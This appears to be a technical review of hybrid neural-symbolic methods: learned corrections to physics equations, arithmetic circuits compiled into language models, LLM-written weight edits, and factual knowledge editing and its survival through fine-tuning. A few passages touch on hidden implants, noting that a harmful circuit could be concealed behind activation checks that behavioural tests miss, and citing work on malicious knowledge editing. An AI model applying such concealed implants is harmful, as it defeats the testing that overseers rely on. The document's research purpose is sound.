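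Both recommenders, KGCN and RippleNet, did badly without the graph's links, but neither used the link labels. When the experimenters gave every item random neighbors, KGCN still scored 96.2, while RippleNet fell to 92.1, close to its score without a graph. RippleNet therefore used information about which items were connected, but KGCN hardly did, even though it needed the links. An audit that only deleted the graph would have wrongly suggested that KGCN relied on the graph's facts.

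### Physical equations with a learned correction

A physical equation can be correct but incomplete, as when an equation for a swinging pendulum leaves out friction. A network can learn the missing part, but it can also learn the whole motion and make the equation unnecessary.

APHYNITY, a method from *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020), is meant to prevent this. It combines an equation with a learned correction and keeps the correction as small as possible. According to *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022), the correction should describe only what the equation can't.

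A simplified version with one adjustable coefficient shows why this works. Let f be the true acceleration, p the equation's prediction when its coefficient is 1, θ the coefficient that training can adjust, and r the learned correction. An exact fit requires

f = θp + r.

Without a penalty, every value of θ allows an exact fit, because the network can learn r = f − θp. At θ = 0, it has replaced the equation completely. Now suppose that training chooses the exact fit with the smallest average of r². Setting the derivative of this average with respect to θ to zero gives

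θ* = average(fp) / average(p²).

This is the ordinary least-squares fit of the equation to the data. The remaining correction is uncorrelated with p, so moving any part δ × p of the equation's output into the network now raises the penalty by δ² × average(p²).

Even a weak penalty leads to the same coefficient in this model. If training minimizes the squared prediction error plus λr², the best correction removes a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the equation's error, or 99 percent when λ = 0.01. The remaining loss is λ/(1 + λ) times the average of (f − θp)², which is still lowest at θ*. However, a weak penalty may take longer to have an effect because its gradient is small.

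Ordinary weight decay doesn't have this advantage because it also penalizes the implanted component. In the two-path model, the implant lost part of its share of the task if it required large weights. If only the other path were penalized, the implant's penalty k would be zero, and the lowest-penalty solution would assign the entire task to the implant.

The penalty ensures that the network uses the equation as much as possible, but not that the coefficient keeps its physical meaning. Suppose a spring pulls with a force of −4x, where x is the displacement, and friction is missing from the equation. Over complete swings, displacement and velocity are almost uncorrelated, so training finds a coefficient close to 4. But if the missing force is −x³ and the displacements are spread evenly between −1 and 1, training finds 4.6, because the two forces are correlated and the coefficient includes part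 of the missing one. The predictions would still be exact, but an engineer who read the coefficient as the spring's stiffness would overestimate it by 15 percent.

*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* reports that, on three kinds of physical system, hybrids gave better forecasts and better estimates of the physical parameters than purely learned models or the incomplete equations alone. Their forecasts were about as good as those of models with the complete equations. The parameter estimates are better evidence than the forecasts that the hybrids used the equations as intended, because if the network had replaced an equation, training would not have pushed that equation's parameters toward their correct values.

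The same approach may work less well for concept models, because a concept layer with many continuous values can carry much more extra information than an equation with a few coefficients. If a penalty closes the side channel, training may make the concepts leak instead. Anyone who uses Debot and Marra's penalty should therefore also test for leakage.

### What each audit proves

The audits examine different parts of a hybrid, so a system can pass one and still fail in a way that another would detect.

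| Audit | What a good result proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the symbols with human labels | The symbols are correct on the labeled inputs | The answer may come from a side channel |
| Shuffle the concept labels and retrain | The retrained model didn't learn to leak | The original model may still use a side channel |
| Remove the side channel | The concepts alone usually give the same answer | Rare answers may depend on the side channel |
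| Add up each part's contribution | The concept layer contributes large numbers | The contributions may cancel or come from unnamed concepts |
| Alter the stored facts and see the answers change | The answers depend on what was altered | The network may use the facts in an unintended way |
| Recover a known physical parameter | The equation does its intended work on these data | The parameter may be wrong if another missing force resembles the equation |

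Checking the symbols tests what the rules receive, and removing the side channel tests whether the answer depends on those symbols, so it is useful to do both. The test inputs should include rare cases and combinations of symbols that were missing from training. For example, a network trained only to add a 0 and a 1 can swap the two symbols and still get that sum right, but it will get 0 + 0 wrong.

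## Circuits grafted into pretrained language models

A fixed component is harder to fit into a pretrained language model than into the hybrids above. The model was trained without the component, so none of its layers has learned to send the component inputs or read its results. The model also has its own, less reliable way of doing the same job. Even so, engineers have placed exact calculators and other specified functions inside such models (the *hosts*), usually without further training. An experiment without further training shows whether the component and the host are compatible, but not whether the component would survive later training.

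### Modules that supply the next token

The simplest approach leaves the host model's layers alone and lets the component's output replace the host's. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Mastering Symbolic Operations* with a framework called Neural Comprehension, which adds small compiled transformers for operations such as addition, subtraction and reversing a string. One checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On the input "1 0", it selects every position, adds the values to get 1, and returns 1 because the total is odd.

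At each step, the host gives every token in its vocabulary a probability between 0 and 1. The module gives 1 to the token it has computed and 0 to the rest of its own vocabulary. The system joins the two lists and outputs the token with the highest number in

(H_L, βH_C),

where H_L holds the host's probabilities, H_C holds the module's values, and β is a switch set to 0 or 1. If β is 0, the module has no effect. If β is 1, the module always wins, even against a host that is 99.9 percent certain of another token. In Weng and colleagues' example, a host working alone might answer 364,425 − 216,582 with 148,843, and the subtraction module corrects this to 147,843.

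The tests covered operations on inputs of 1 to 40 digits. A language model fine-tuned on 10 to 20 digits did best in that range and worse on shorter and longer inputs, while the system with compiled modules stayed highly accurate throughout. These results don't show what further training would do to the combined system. In this design, the switch also controls whether the module is used, so the host model doesn't have to adopt it.

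### Learning when to call a calculator

If the model has to learn when to use a built-in calculator, the calculator again competes with the model's other paths during training. A switch that is strictly 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training needs either a switch that allows values in between or labeled examples of when to call the calculator.

Consider an invented case with a soft switch. The switch opens with probability g, the calculator is always right, and the host alone gives the correct token a probability of p. The probability of a correct answer is then

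P = g + (1 − g)p.

If the loss is −log P and g = σ(a), gradient descent raises a at the rate g(1 − g)(1 − p)/P. With g = 0.1 and p = 0.2, this rate is about 0.26. If the host is already right 99 percent of the time (p = 0.99), the rate falls to about 0.0009, which is 280 times slower. The switch therefore learns almost entirely from problems the host gets wrong, so training only on easy sums would leave even a perfect calculator unused.

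Once the switch is open, the calculator reduces the pressure that the error puts on the host to raise p. That pressure is (1 − g)/P, which at p = 0.2 is 5 without a calculator and only 0.11 when g is 0.9. A host that gets the calculator early may never learn to do the sums itself, which makes it more dependent on the switch opening correctly. The switch could also learn to respond to a cue that accompanies arithmetic in the training data, such as an equals sign, so a test should include inputs that contain the cue but no sum.

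### A calculator beside the host's own features

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah places circuits that add, subtract and multiply among the layers of two open language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah's compiler calculates the circuits' weights directly, without gradient steps or arithmetic examples.

Both hosts have a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions. Clearing some of these for the circuit raised Granite's perplexity on ordinary text from 14 to 1,743, though the model got 97.5 percent of the sums right. Sah instead widened the residual stream, by 1,140 dimensions in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The host's weights neither read from the new dimensions nor write to them.

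Normalization still connects the two parts. Before each layer, the host divides its values by their root mean square, taken over all dimensions. Adding 1,140 values close to zero multiplies Granite's root mean square by √(2,560/3,700), or 0.83, so every normal feature comes out at 1.2 times its correct size. Sah compensates by multiplying the host's normalization weights by 0.83. Without this correction, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, dropped from 76.7 to 57.5 percent in Granite and from 92.7 to 38.5 percent in Qwen, which had received more new dimensions.

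Normalization also rescales the circuit's values, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens. The circuit therefore carries a reference value of 1 alongside its numbers. If normalization turns a 7 into 0.14, it also turns the reference into 0.02, and their ratio is still 7. Sah proves that a single MLP layer of the kind these host models use can't make an exact yes-or-no decision at every possible scale, so the circuit splits the decision across two layers and sums many units tuned to different scales.

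The circuit activates only when it detects a complete, supported expression before an equals sign. Numbers can have up to six digits, and the two factors in a multiplication can have at most seven digits in total. The circuit stays inactive for decimals, longer chains of operations, dollar amounts and computer code. It activated on none of 10,400 prompts outside its domain. When Sah removed the checks that control activation, it activated on 27 percent of such prompts in Granite and 36 percent in Qwen. Arithmetic accuracy also fell, to 66.7 percent in Granite and 36 percent in Qwen. Someone could hide a harmful circuit with similar checks, and Sah warns that ordinary tests of behavior couldn't reliably find it.

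On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuit's output was correct 99.17 percent of the time in Granite and 100 percent in Qwen. The unmodified models got 15.67 and 47.33 percent right. The final text was slightly less accurate, at 97.08 and 99.50 percent, because the host model sometimes kept writing digits after the circuit had finished. For −7 × −32,270, for example, Qwen added a zero to the circuit's correct answer of 225,890. This happened less often when the problem was part of a sentence.

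General ability did not decline. Average accuracy on five tests with 4,392 questions in total went from 56.47 to 56.92 percent in Granite and from 66.14 to 66.37 percent in Qwen. But the circuit hardly helped with word problems, where scores on the full GSM8K test rose by 1 point in Granite and 0.8 in Qwen. The host models could probably do most of the small sums already, and the circuit abstains on the dollar amounts that often appear in these problems.

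### Correct results that the host misread

An earlier version of the Granite circuit failed even though its arithmetic was almost perfect. Granite normally represents up to three digits with one token, so 64 is one token and 1,245 is two, "1" and "245", but the earlier circuit wrote each digit as a separate token.

On 60 GSM8K problems, this lowered accuracy from 68.33 to 36.67 percent. Granite got 19 problems wrong that it had previously solved, and solved no new ones. In 18 of the 19, everything the circuit had calculated was correct. Granite misread the results when it used them in the next step:

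| Circuit's result | Tokens it wrote | What Granite did next |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6, 4 | Gave 6.4 as the final answer |
| 80 | 8, 0 | Calculated 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 84 | 8, 4 | Calculated 840 / 12 = 70 |
| 1,250 | 1, 2, 5, 0 | Rejected the correct result as wrong |

In the remaining problem, the circuit never activated. Small rounding differences had changed the host's text.

Sah confirmed the cause by giving unmodified Granite the same text with each number split into single-digit tokens. It made the same kinds of mistakes, such as turning 1,245 into "1.2.4.5". With the usual tokens, it correctly went on to divide 1,245 by 15. When Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in Granite's usual format, accuracy on the 60 problems returned to 70 percent. Qwen didn't have this problem because it normally writes one digit per token.

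The outcome resembles repurposing, since the circuit's output didn't have the effect in the host that its designer intended, but training hadn't caused the mismatch. On plain sums, the single-digit version scored 99.42 percent and its replacement 97.08 percent. A developer who tested only the calculator's arithmetic would therefore have picked the single-digit version, which nearly halved the host's score on word problems. The test has to include tasks in which the host uses the component's output for something else.

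### Why the graft may be fragile

The circuit's accuracy depends on numerical precision even without training. Five of the seven errors the single-digit version made in Granite came from the model's 16-bit number format. In one, a faulty carry turned −348 × 29 into −9,082 instead of −10,092. The circuit got all five right in 32-bit precision. A circuit for six-digit division got all 10,000 test cases right in 32-bit precision but only 56.1 percent in 16-bit. Rounding the circuit's weights to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory, broke the calculator. Sah's solution is to round only the host model's weights and keep the circuit in 32 bits.

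Sah did no training after insertion, so the results show only that the circuit and host are compatible. Fine-tuning the whole model would probably break the separation between them. The weights connecting them are zero, but those that multiply the circuit's nonzero reference value would still receive a gradient, so the first update would begin to connect the two unless the trainer held those weights at zero. Even tiny changes to such weights harmed Lehmann's game-playing networks.

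### Language models as weight editors

Sah's compiler follows fixed formulas. In weight-space programming, a language model instead works out what a network's weights compute and decides what to change. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains that the approach differs from established ways of editing a model's facts, which calculate the change with a formula and use gradients to choose its target.

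Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The edit mainly made the model less likely to get stuck in a loop, rather than giving it a new ability. Barry (2026) points out in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that 93 percent of the original model's answers had run into the length limit because the model kept repeating the same few lines. After the edit, 33 percent reached it. Scores on a test of following instructions also tripled, which fits a general repair better than a new mathematical circuit. GPT-6 Astra couldn't meaningfully improve mathematics in Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck in this way.

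The edit worked by pushing the residual stream away from the direction in which it drifts during repetition. GPT-6 Astra took about eight hours to find it, while Barry found a comparable edit in a few minutes with a linear program, a standard optimization method. Barry's edit changed an eighth as many weights. A second analysis, cited in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), also classifies the edit as a form of *activation steering*, or shifting a model's internal values in a chosen direction.

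### Edits that install a specified function

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, offer clearer examples of implants, though in small networks rather than large language models. Claude Opus 5.5 examines a trained network and writes a program p that calculates new weights:

W′ = p(W, I),

where W stands for the old weights and I for information about the task, such as a rule or a few examples. Claude can check up to eight candidates, and the procedure rejects those that do too much damage to existing abilities.

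One network had learned SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it failed on every command that combined "jump" with other words. Claude's program set the internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added output weights for the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the new combinations from 0 to 99.8 percent, without affecting the old commands. The network uses 128 numbers to represent each word, so the 257 are probably one word's representation, one row of output weights and a bias. Fine-tuning on commands generated from SCAN's grammar reached 99.6 percent but changed 152,718 weights. The small edit was enough because the network could already combine words.

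Another edit built a new computation. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 percent on noisy pictures. Claude found that the noise shifted the network's internal values in a consistent direction, and rewrote rarely used units as gates of the form

g = GELU(u) − GELU(u − K), with u = k(d·z − t).

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, z holds the network's values for one part of the image, and d is the direction of the noise. If z lies well below the threshold t along d, both terms are close to zero. If z lies well above t, the gate levels off at K, and the network subtracts the shift that Claude's program measured.

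Adding the three gates raised accuracy on noisy images by 33 points. The main gate opened for 99.5 percent of the parts of noisy images and 0.5 percent of the parts of clean ones. Removing it cut the net gain from 31.75 to 10.05 points, and removing all three gates eliminated the gain. The network therefore used the gates immediately, without any training. The choice of units hardly mattered, since the main gate worked just as well in two units chosen at random.

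### Copied edits and second edits

Li and colleagues also tried the edits on five other image classifiers that had the same design but were trained separately. Copying the changed weights didn't help, and the average effects of the ten edits ranged from −1.42 to +0.01 points. Rerunning the programs, which measured each new network and calculated new weights for it, preserved 83 to 110 percent of the original gain. Separately trained networks can do the same job with different units and directions, so a weight that suits one network has no particular meaning in another. Copying worked between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, preserving 96 and 87 percent of the gain from a rerun.

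Saving the program that builds an implant may therefore be better than saving the finished weights. If later training changes the host's internal representations, the program can measure them again, as long as the features it looks for still exist.

A second edit can preserve the first. After installing the noise gates, Li and colleagues had Claude write six programs for low-contrast images. These improved accuracy on such images by 5 to 14.5 points and changed the gain from the noise gates by no more than 0.23 points. But Claude had the first program's code and could test its candidates on noisy images, and none of the six programs touched the main gate's two units.

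The result was very different when the second program took no account of the first. Li and colleagues ran a contrast program written for the original network on the edited one. It searched for units that are idle on clean images, found the two that held the noise gate, and reused them, which broke 1,224 of 4,000 answers on noisy images. A procedure that examines only ordinary inputs cannot distinguish a component that acts only in rare situations from spare capacity, so methods that shrink a network by deleting inactive units could remove such components by mistake.

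### A comparison with fine-tuning

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared editing a language model's weights with fine-tuning it. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to learn six tasks from 16 examples each, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and doubling a number. The unedited model averaged 89.3 percent accuracy with the examples in its prompt. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the edited and fine-tuned models, which did not have the examples in their prompts.

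| Method | Finished runs | All runs | Only the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.5 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 92.6 | 81.0 |
| Four fine-tuning methods | 86.5–88.2 | 86.5–88.2 | 86.5–88.2 |

In the first two columns, the editors could add examples from their own knowledge, and some of these were also in the hidden test. In the last column, which removes this advantage, fine-tuning was slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon and clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's figure in that column comes from a single split of the data.

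The editors usually measured how the 16 examples shifted the residual stream, then wrote this shift, v, into the weights. In the most compact edits, an MLP unit compares the last token of the prompt, x, with a stored pattern, k. The unit adds v when k·x is close to 1. When k·x is close to zero, it adds about (k·x)²v, which is almost nothing.

The stored pattern responded mostly to the prompt's format rather than the task. The unit's typical activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. The edits therefore depended heavily on wording. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13 percent with Claude Fable 5.1's edits, compared with 89 percent with examples in the prompt and 48 percent for one of the fine-tuned models.

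In another experiment, the specification given to GPT-6 Astra listed four wordings that its edits had to work with. Average accuracy on these rose from 32 to 78 percent, but on five other wordings it was only 21 percent. Adding wordings to the specification thus improved accuracy mainly on those wordings.

Finding the intended unit in the weights also didn't prove that it was responsible for the edit's accuracy. Skianis and Likas separated the recognizable part of each of 47 edits from the other changes. In 37 of them, this part alone preserved at least 90 percent of the edit's accuracy. In five others, the accuracy depended on both parts, and in the last five, the other changes produced it and bypassed the unit.

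On larger models, the edits sometimes did better than fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, six finished edits averaged 89.7 percent, compared with 73 and 79 percent for two fine-tuning methods. The advantage came from spelling tasks, such as finding a word's last letter, for which the editor could write the rule itself. But one edit to a 14-billion-parameter model scored 99 percent on that task while raising perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to over 10,000. Skianis and Likas tested the edited models without training them further.

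### Cases where training followed

Li and colleagues trained some of their image classifiers after editing them, updating only the weights that the program had changed. They used 64 examples of the new condition and 64 clean images. The noise edit's net gain rose from 31.75 to 33.35 points, and the contrast edit's stayed at about 18. Training the same weights from their original values gained only 3.60 points for noise and 0.72 for contrast, so gradient descent could preserve and slightly improve solutions that it didn't find by itself.

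This is evidence that the gates survived training, but under favorable conditions. The training data rewarded the installed function, and freezing the rest of the network prevented it from developing an alternative path. The scores also don't show whether the gates still computed exactly what Claude had written. A harder test would train the whole network on only clean images, where the noise gate is almost always closed.

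In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Youngseong Kim reversed the usual order by training a language model around existing components. Another language model wrote a program that counts patterns in a large collection of text and stores the results in tables. The tables make up 97 percent of the finished model's stored data. Kim froze them and trained a 103-million-parameter network that reads them through an Engram module and a second gate at the output.

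After training on 10 billion tokens, this model had a perplexity of 46.4 on new text, compared with 52.1 for a model without tables that had the same number of trainable parameters. The trained network evidently benefits from the tables. An experimenter could test how much it relies on their contents by altering selected entries, as Raman and colleagues did with knowledge graphs.

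## Edited facts followed through later training

Few of the grafted circuits above went through later training. More evidence comes from *knowledge editing*, which changes single facts in a pretrained language model. Each edit implants one association, such as "the Space Needle is in Paris", and a model can hold thousands of them. Researchers can therefore fine-tune an edited model on something else and count how many edits survive.

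### Writing one association into the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal values one at a time. Apart from values just before the answer, the ones that did most to recover the answer were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and came mainly from the MLPs.

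ROME treats the second weight matrix W of one such MLP as a memory. It maps a *key* k, the activity pattern for a subject, to a *value* Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME averages the key k* over several texts that end with the subject's name. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, without changing any weights. Finally, a formula writes the pair into the matrix:

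W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that map k* exactly to v*, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the old keys.

Suppose the old keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W returns every key unchanged, but the edited matrix should return (3, 1) for the new key (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25 and Λ = (1.6, 0). The update adds 0.4 times the key's first number plus 1.6 times its second number to the first number of the output. For (1, 1), this adds the required 2. The outputs for the old keys shift by 0.8 and 1.6, for a total squared error of 3.2. An update that ignored C would shift them by 2 and 1, for a total squared error of 5.

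Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, minimizes the combined squared error on old and new keys:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the changes their values need, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the difference: ROME enforces the new association exactly, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. In the example, with C₀ = C, MEMIT would raise the output for (1, 1) by 1.11 instead of 2.

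MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and the pattern continues through layer 8, so each layer contributes about the same amount.

A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to the *null space* of the old keys, the directions in which they have no component. If (2, 0) were the only old key, AlphaEdit could add twice the key's second number to the output. This would raise the new key's output by 2 and leave the old key's output unchanged. If (0, 1) were also an old key, no such direction would be left.

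### How many edits survive fine-tuning

In the largest before-and-after study, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in each model and then fine-tuned it, in most cases on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning. The edits come from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and an edit counts as working only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

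| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

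Full fine-tuning left almost all the edits in GPT-J working but removed most of those in Llama-2. Fewer edits survived than the lowest scores indicate, because zsRE consists of real facts and models can answer some of the questions correctly without editing. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2 percent on this dataset in the ROME experiments, so AlphaEdit's score of 24.7 percent suggests that its edits had almost no remaining effect.

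Llama-3.1 8B also lost edits. Cheng and colleagues edited it with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. Fine-tuning with DoRA then reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits from 82.2 to 63.4 percent. Edits made in larger batches were usually less durable. In GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the success rate of MEMIT edits by 15 percentage points with 1,000 edits and by 30 with 10,000.

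The measured loss depends heavily on what counts as success. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, the model only has to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one for an edit to succeed. By this standard, the loss in the same 10,000-edit experiment was 4.8 points instead of 30.

Cheng and colleagues also report that 25.3 percent of successful edits later failed when AlphaEdit had made 10,000 edits in GPT-J. But LoRA reduced the overall success rate in that experiment from 89.8 to 50.0 percent, which would require at least 44 percent of the successful edits to fail. The two measures probably score answers differently, so it is safer to rely on the success rates.

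Edits tended to survive fine-tuning when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", while an edit with a rare answer like "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, was lost. Some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can suppress one another, so removing one can let another take effect.

### Edited facts compared with learned ones

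Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in pretraining. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) therefore compares 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model already knew. The experimenters removed training texts that shared keywords with the facts, so that the new data couldn't contradict or reinforce them. After instruction tuning, Llama-3 8B retained these shares of the facts:

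| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained network to calculate the edits. Later fine-tuning removed almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but hardly any more of the pretrained facts. The edits seem as durable as pretrained facts because the model had already lost about a fifth of its pretrained facts during editing. MALMEN changed the last six layers, ROME changed layer 6 and single-layer fine-tuning changed layer 1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the location.

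Edited facts didn't last as long as pretrained facts, even though ROME raised the average probability of its new answers above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for pretrained ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* suggests that this is because pretrained facts appear in many different wordings during training and are stored across several layers, while an edit relies on one wording and one place. Adding paraphrases to the edits did make them last longer.

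The kind of later training matters too. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits degraded most under training on ordinary web text, the closest test so far to continued pretraining. Edits made by MALMEN or single-layer fine-tuning degraded most under training on short factual statements.

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. *EtCon* (2025) describes a method that edits a fact, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to use the new fact in its answers. Removing the reward for consistency reduced reliability from 67.1 to 51.6 percent, and the model often gave the new answer and then immediately retracted it. Because this training targets the edited facts, it can't show whether edits survive reinforcement learning on something else. No published study seems to have tested that.

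### Freezing the edited layers

In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, freezing the edited layer preserved more edits, and training only layers far from it preserved even more. But freezing also slowed fine-tuning and limited what the model could learn, and it would be impractical if most layers contained edits.

Cheng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from an experiment on Llama-2 with AlphaEdit. When they trained only the unedited layers, 72 percent of 100 edits and 60.3 percent of 1,000 edits still worked, which they compare with 98 and 90.6 percent after training all layers. However, the figures for training all layers are identical to the ones they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The corresponding figures for Llama-2 are 61 and 56.9 percent. If the Llama-2 figures are the right comparison, leaving the edited layers alone helped a little,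 in agreement with the other study.

Even then, more than a quarter of the edits failed although their own weights hadn't changed. LoRA is further evidence that edits can fail this way, because it never changes the original weights, and removing its added matrices would restore the edits. So LoRA changed the computation around these edits without overwriting them.

This may also explain why AlphaEdit sometimes did worse than MEMIT. With 100 edits in Llama-2, LoRA reduced AlphaEdit's success by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. One possible cause is that fine-tuning changes the keys. AlphaEdit uses only the part of a subject's key that old keys lack. If that part is small, the edit needs large weights, and even a slight change in the key will have a large effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space because nothing there affects the loss.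 This is less likely, because the null space's weights get no gradient if the new training data don't use it.

### When one edit disturbs another

Later edits can also make an earlier edit fail. Suppose that, after the edit in the example above, ROME raises the output for another key, (1, 2), by 2. It uses the same C, which doesn't include the first edited key. The second update therefore also raises the output for (1, 1), from the 3 set by the first edit to about 4.06.

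These errors accumulate over successive edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J one at a time. Afterward, the model got only 21.0 percent of the new answers right, compared with 26.4 percent before editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27.0 to 0.9 percent. When they made the same edits in one batch with MEMIT, the model got 96.7 percent of the new answers right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent.

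MEMIT has the same problem if it makes edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J slowly lost earlier edits and then collapsed. Sudden jumps in the edited weights coincided with the collapse.

AlphaEdit's null-space projection delays the interference but doesn't prevent it. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), a model with 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits did well on the last 200 and much worse on the first 200. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a large decline at 8,000 edits. Ananth K S and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original results within the same scope but found that the protection weakened with many more edits. Many successive edits also damaged the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests.

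Edits made with newer methods last longer. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space after each round of edits, so that new edits avoid the earlier ones. HiEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to help choose where to edit, still performed well after 20,000 edits. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang et al. (2026) restricted fine-tuning to selected parts of the network. Their method sustained 100,000 edits without a loss of general ability, and also worked on models with 72 billion parameters. These results show that interference need not limit editing at this scale, but they concern later edits, not later training on other tasks. As with the successive weight programs for image classifiers, a procedure can protect earlier changes much more easily if it takes them into account.

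### Using a fact or only reciting it

A model may repeat an edited fact without being able to reason with it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes this as a common failure. For example, after an edit gives a country a new prime minister, the model names the new prime minister but doesn't update its answer about which party the prime minister leads.

The standard test is *MQuAKE* (2023), a set of questions that each combine two to four facts. In GPT-J, accuracy was much higher on questions with two facts than on those with three or four, and it fell as the number of edits increased. More recently, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found a gap between reciting edited facts and reasoning with them. The gap appeared with several editing methods and was larger in smaller models.

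He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, identify three causes by placing ROME edits at different depths:

- An edit in a late layer may supply the prime minister's name after the layers that could have looked up the party have already run.
- Edits in later layers also generalize less well.
- The model sometimes gives the edited answer whatever the question, for example by naming the prime minister when asked for the party.

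Repeating the edit in several layers raised accuracy on two-fact questions by at least 15.5 points, from about 16 percent. However, it also affected more unrelated facts and made the text less natural.

A model could answer some of the test questions correctly without reasoning, by repeating the edited answer in every context. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) points out that in 1,852 cases of a 3,000-case version of MQuAKE, the new answer to an edited fact is also the final answer to the question. A good test therefore needs questions whose final answer appears in none of the edits.

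### Whether the old fact is still there

If an edit leaves the old fact in place, it overlays the fact rather than replacing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each combination of model and method, they used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero, with the aim of making the model prefer the old answers again. They then applied the mask to edits it hadn't been trained on.

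The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the layer's weights. With the masks applied, the models preferred the old answer for 68 to 82 percent of the unseen edits, and their top prediction was the same as before editing for 60 to 78 percent. Because the masks were trained on other facts, they couldn't have supplied the old answers, so the information must have survived in the network.

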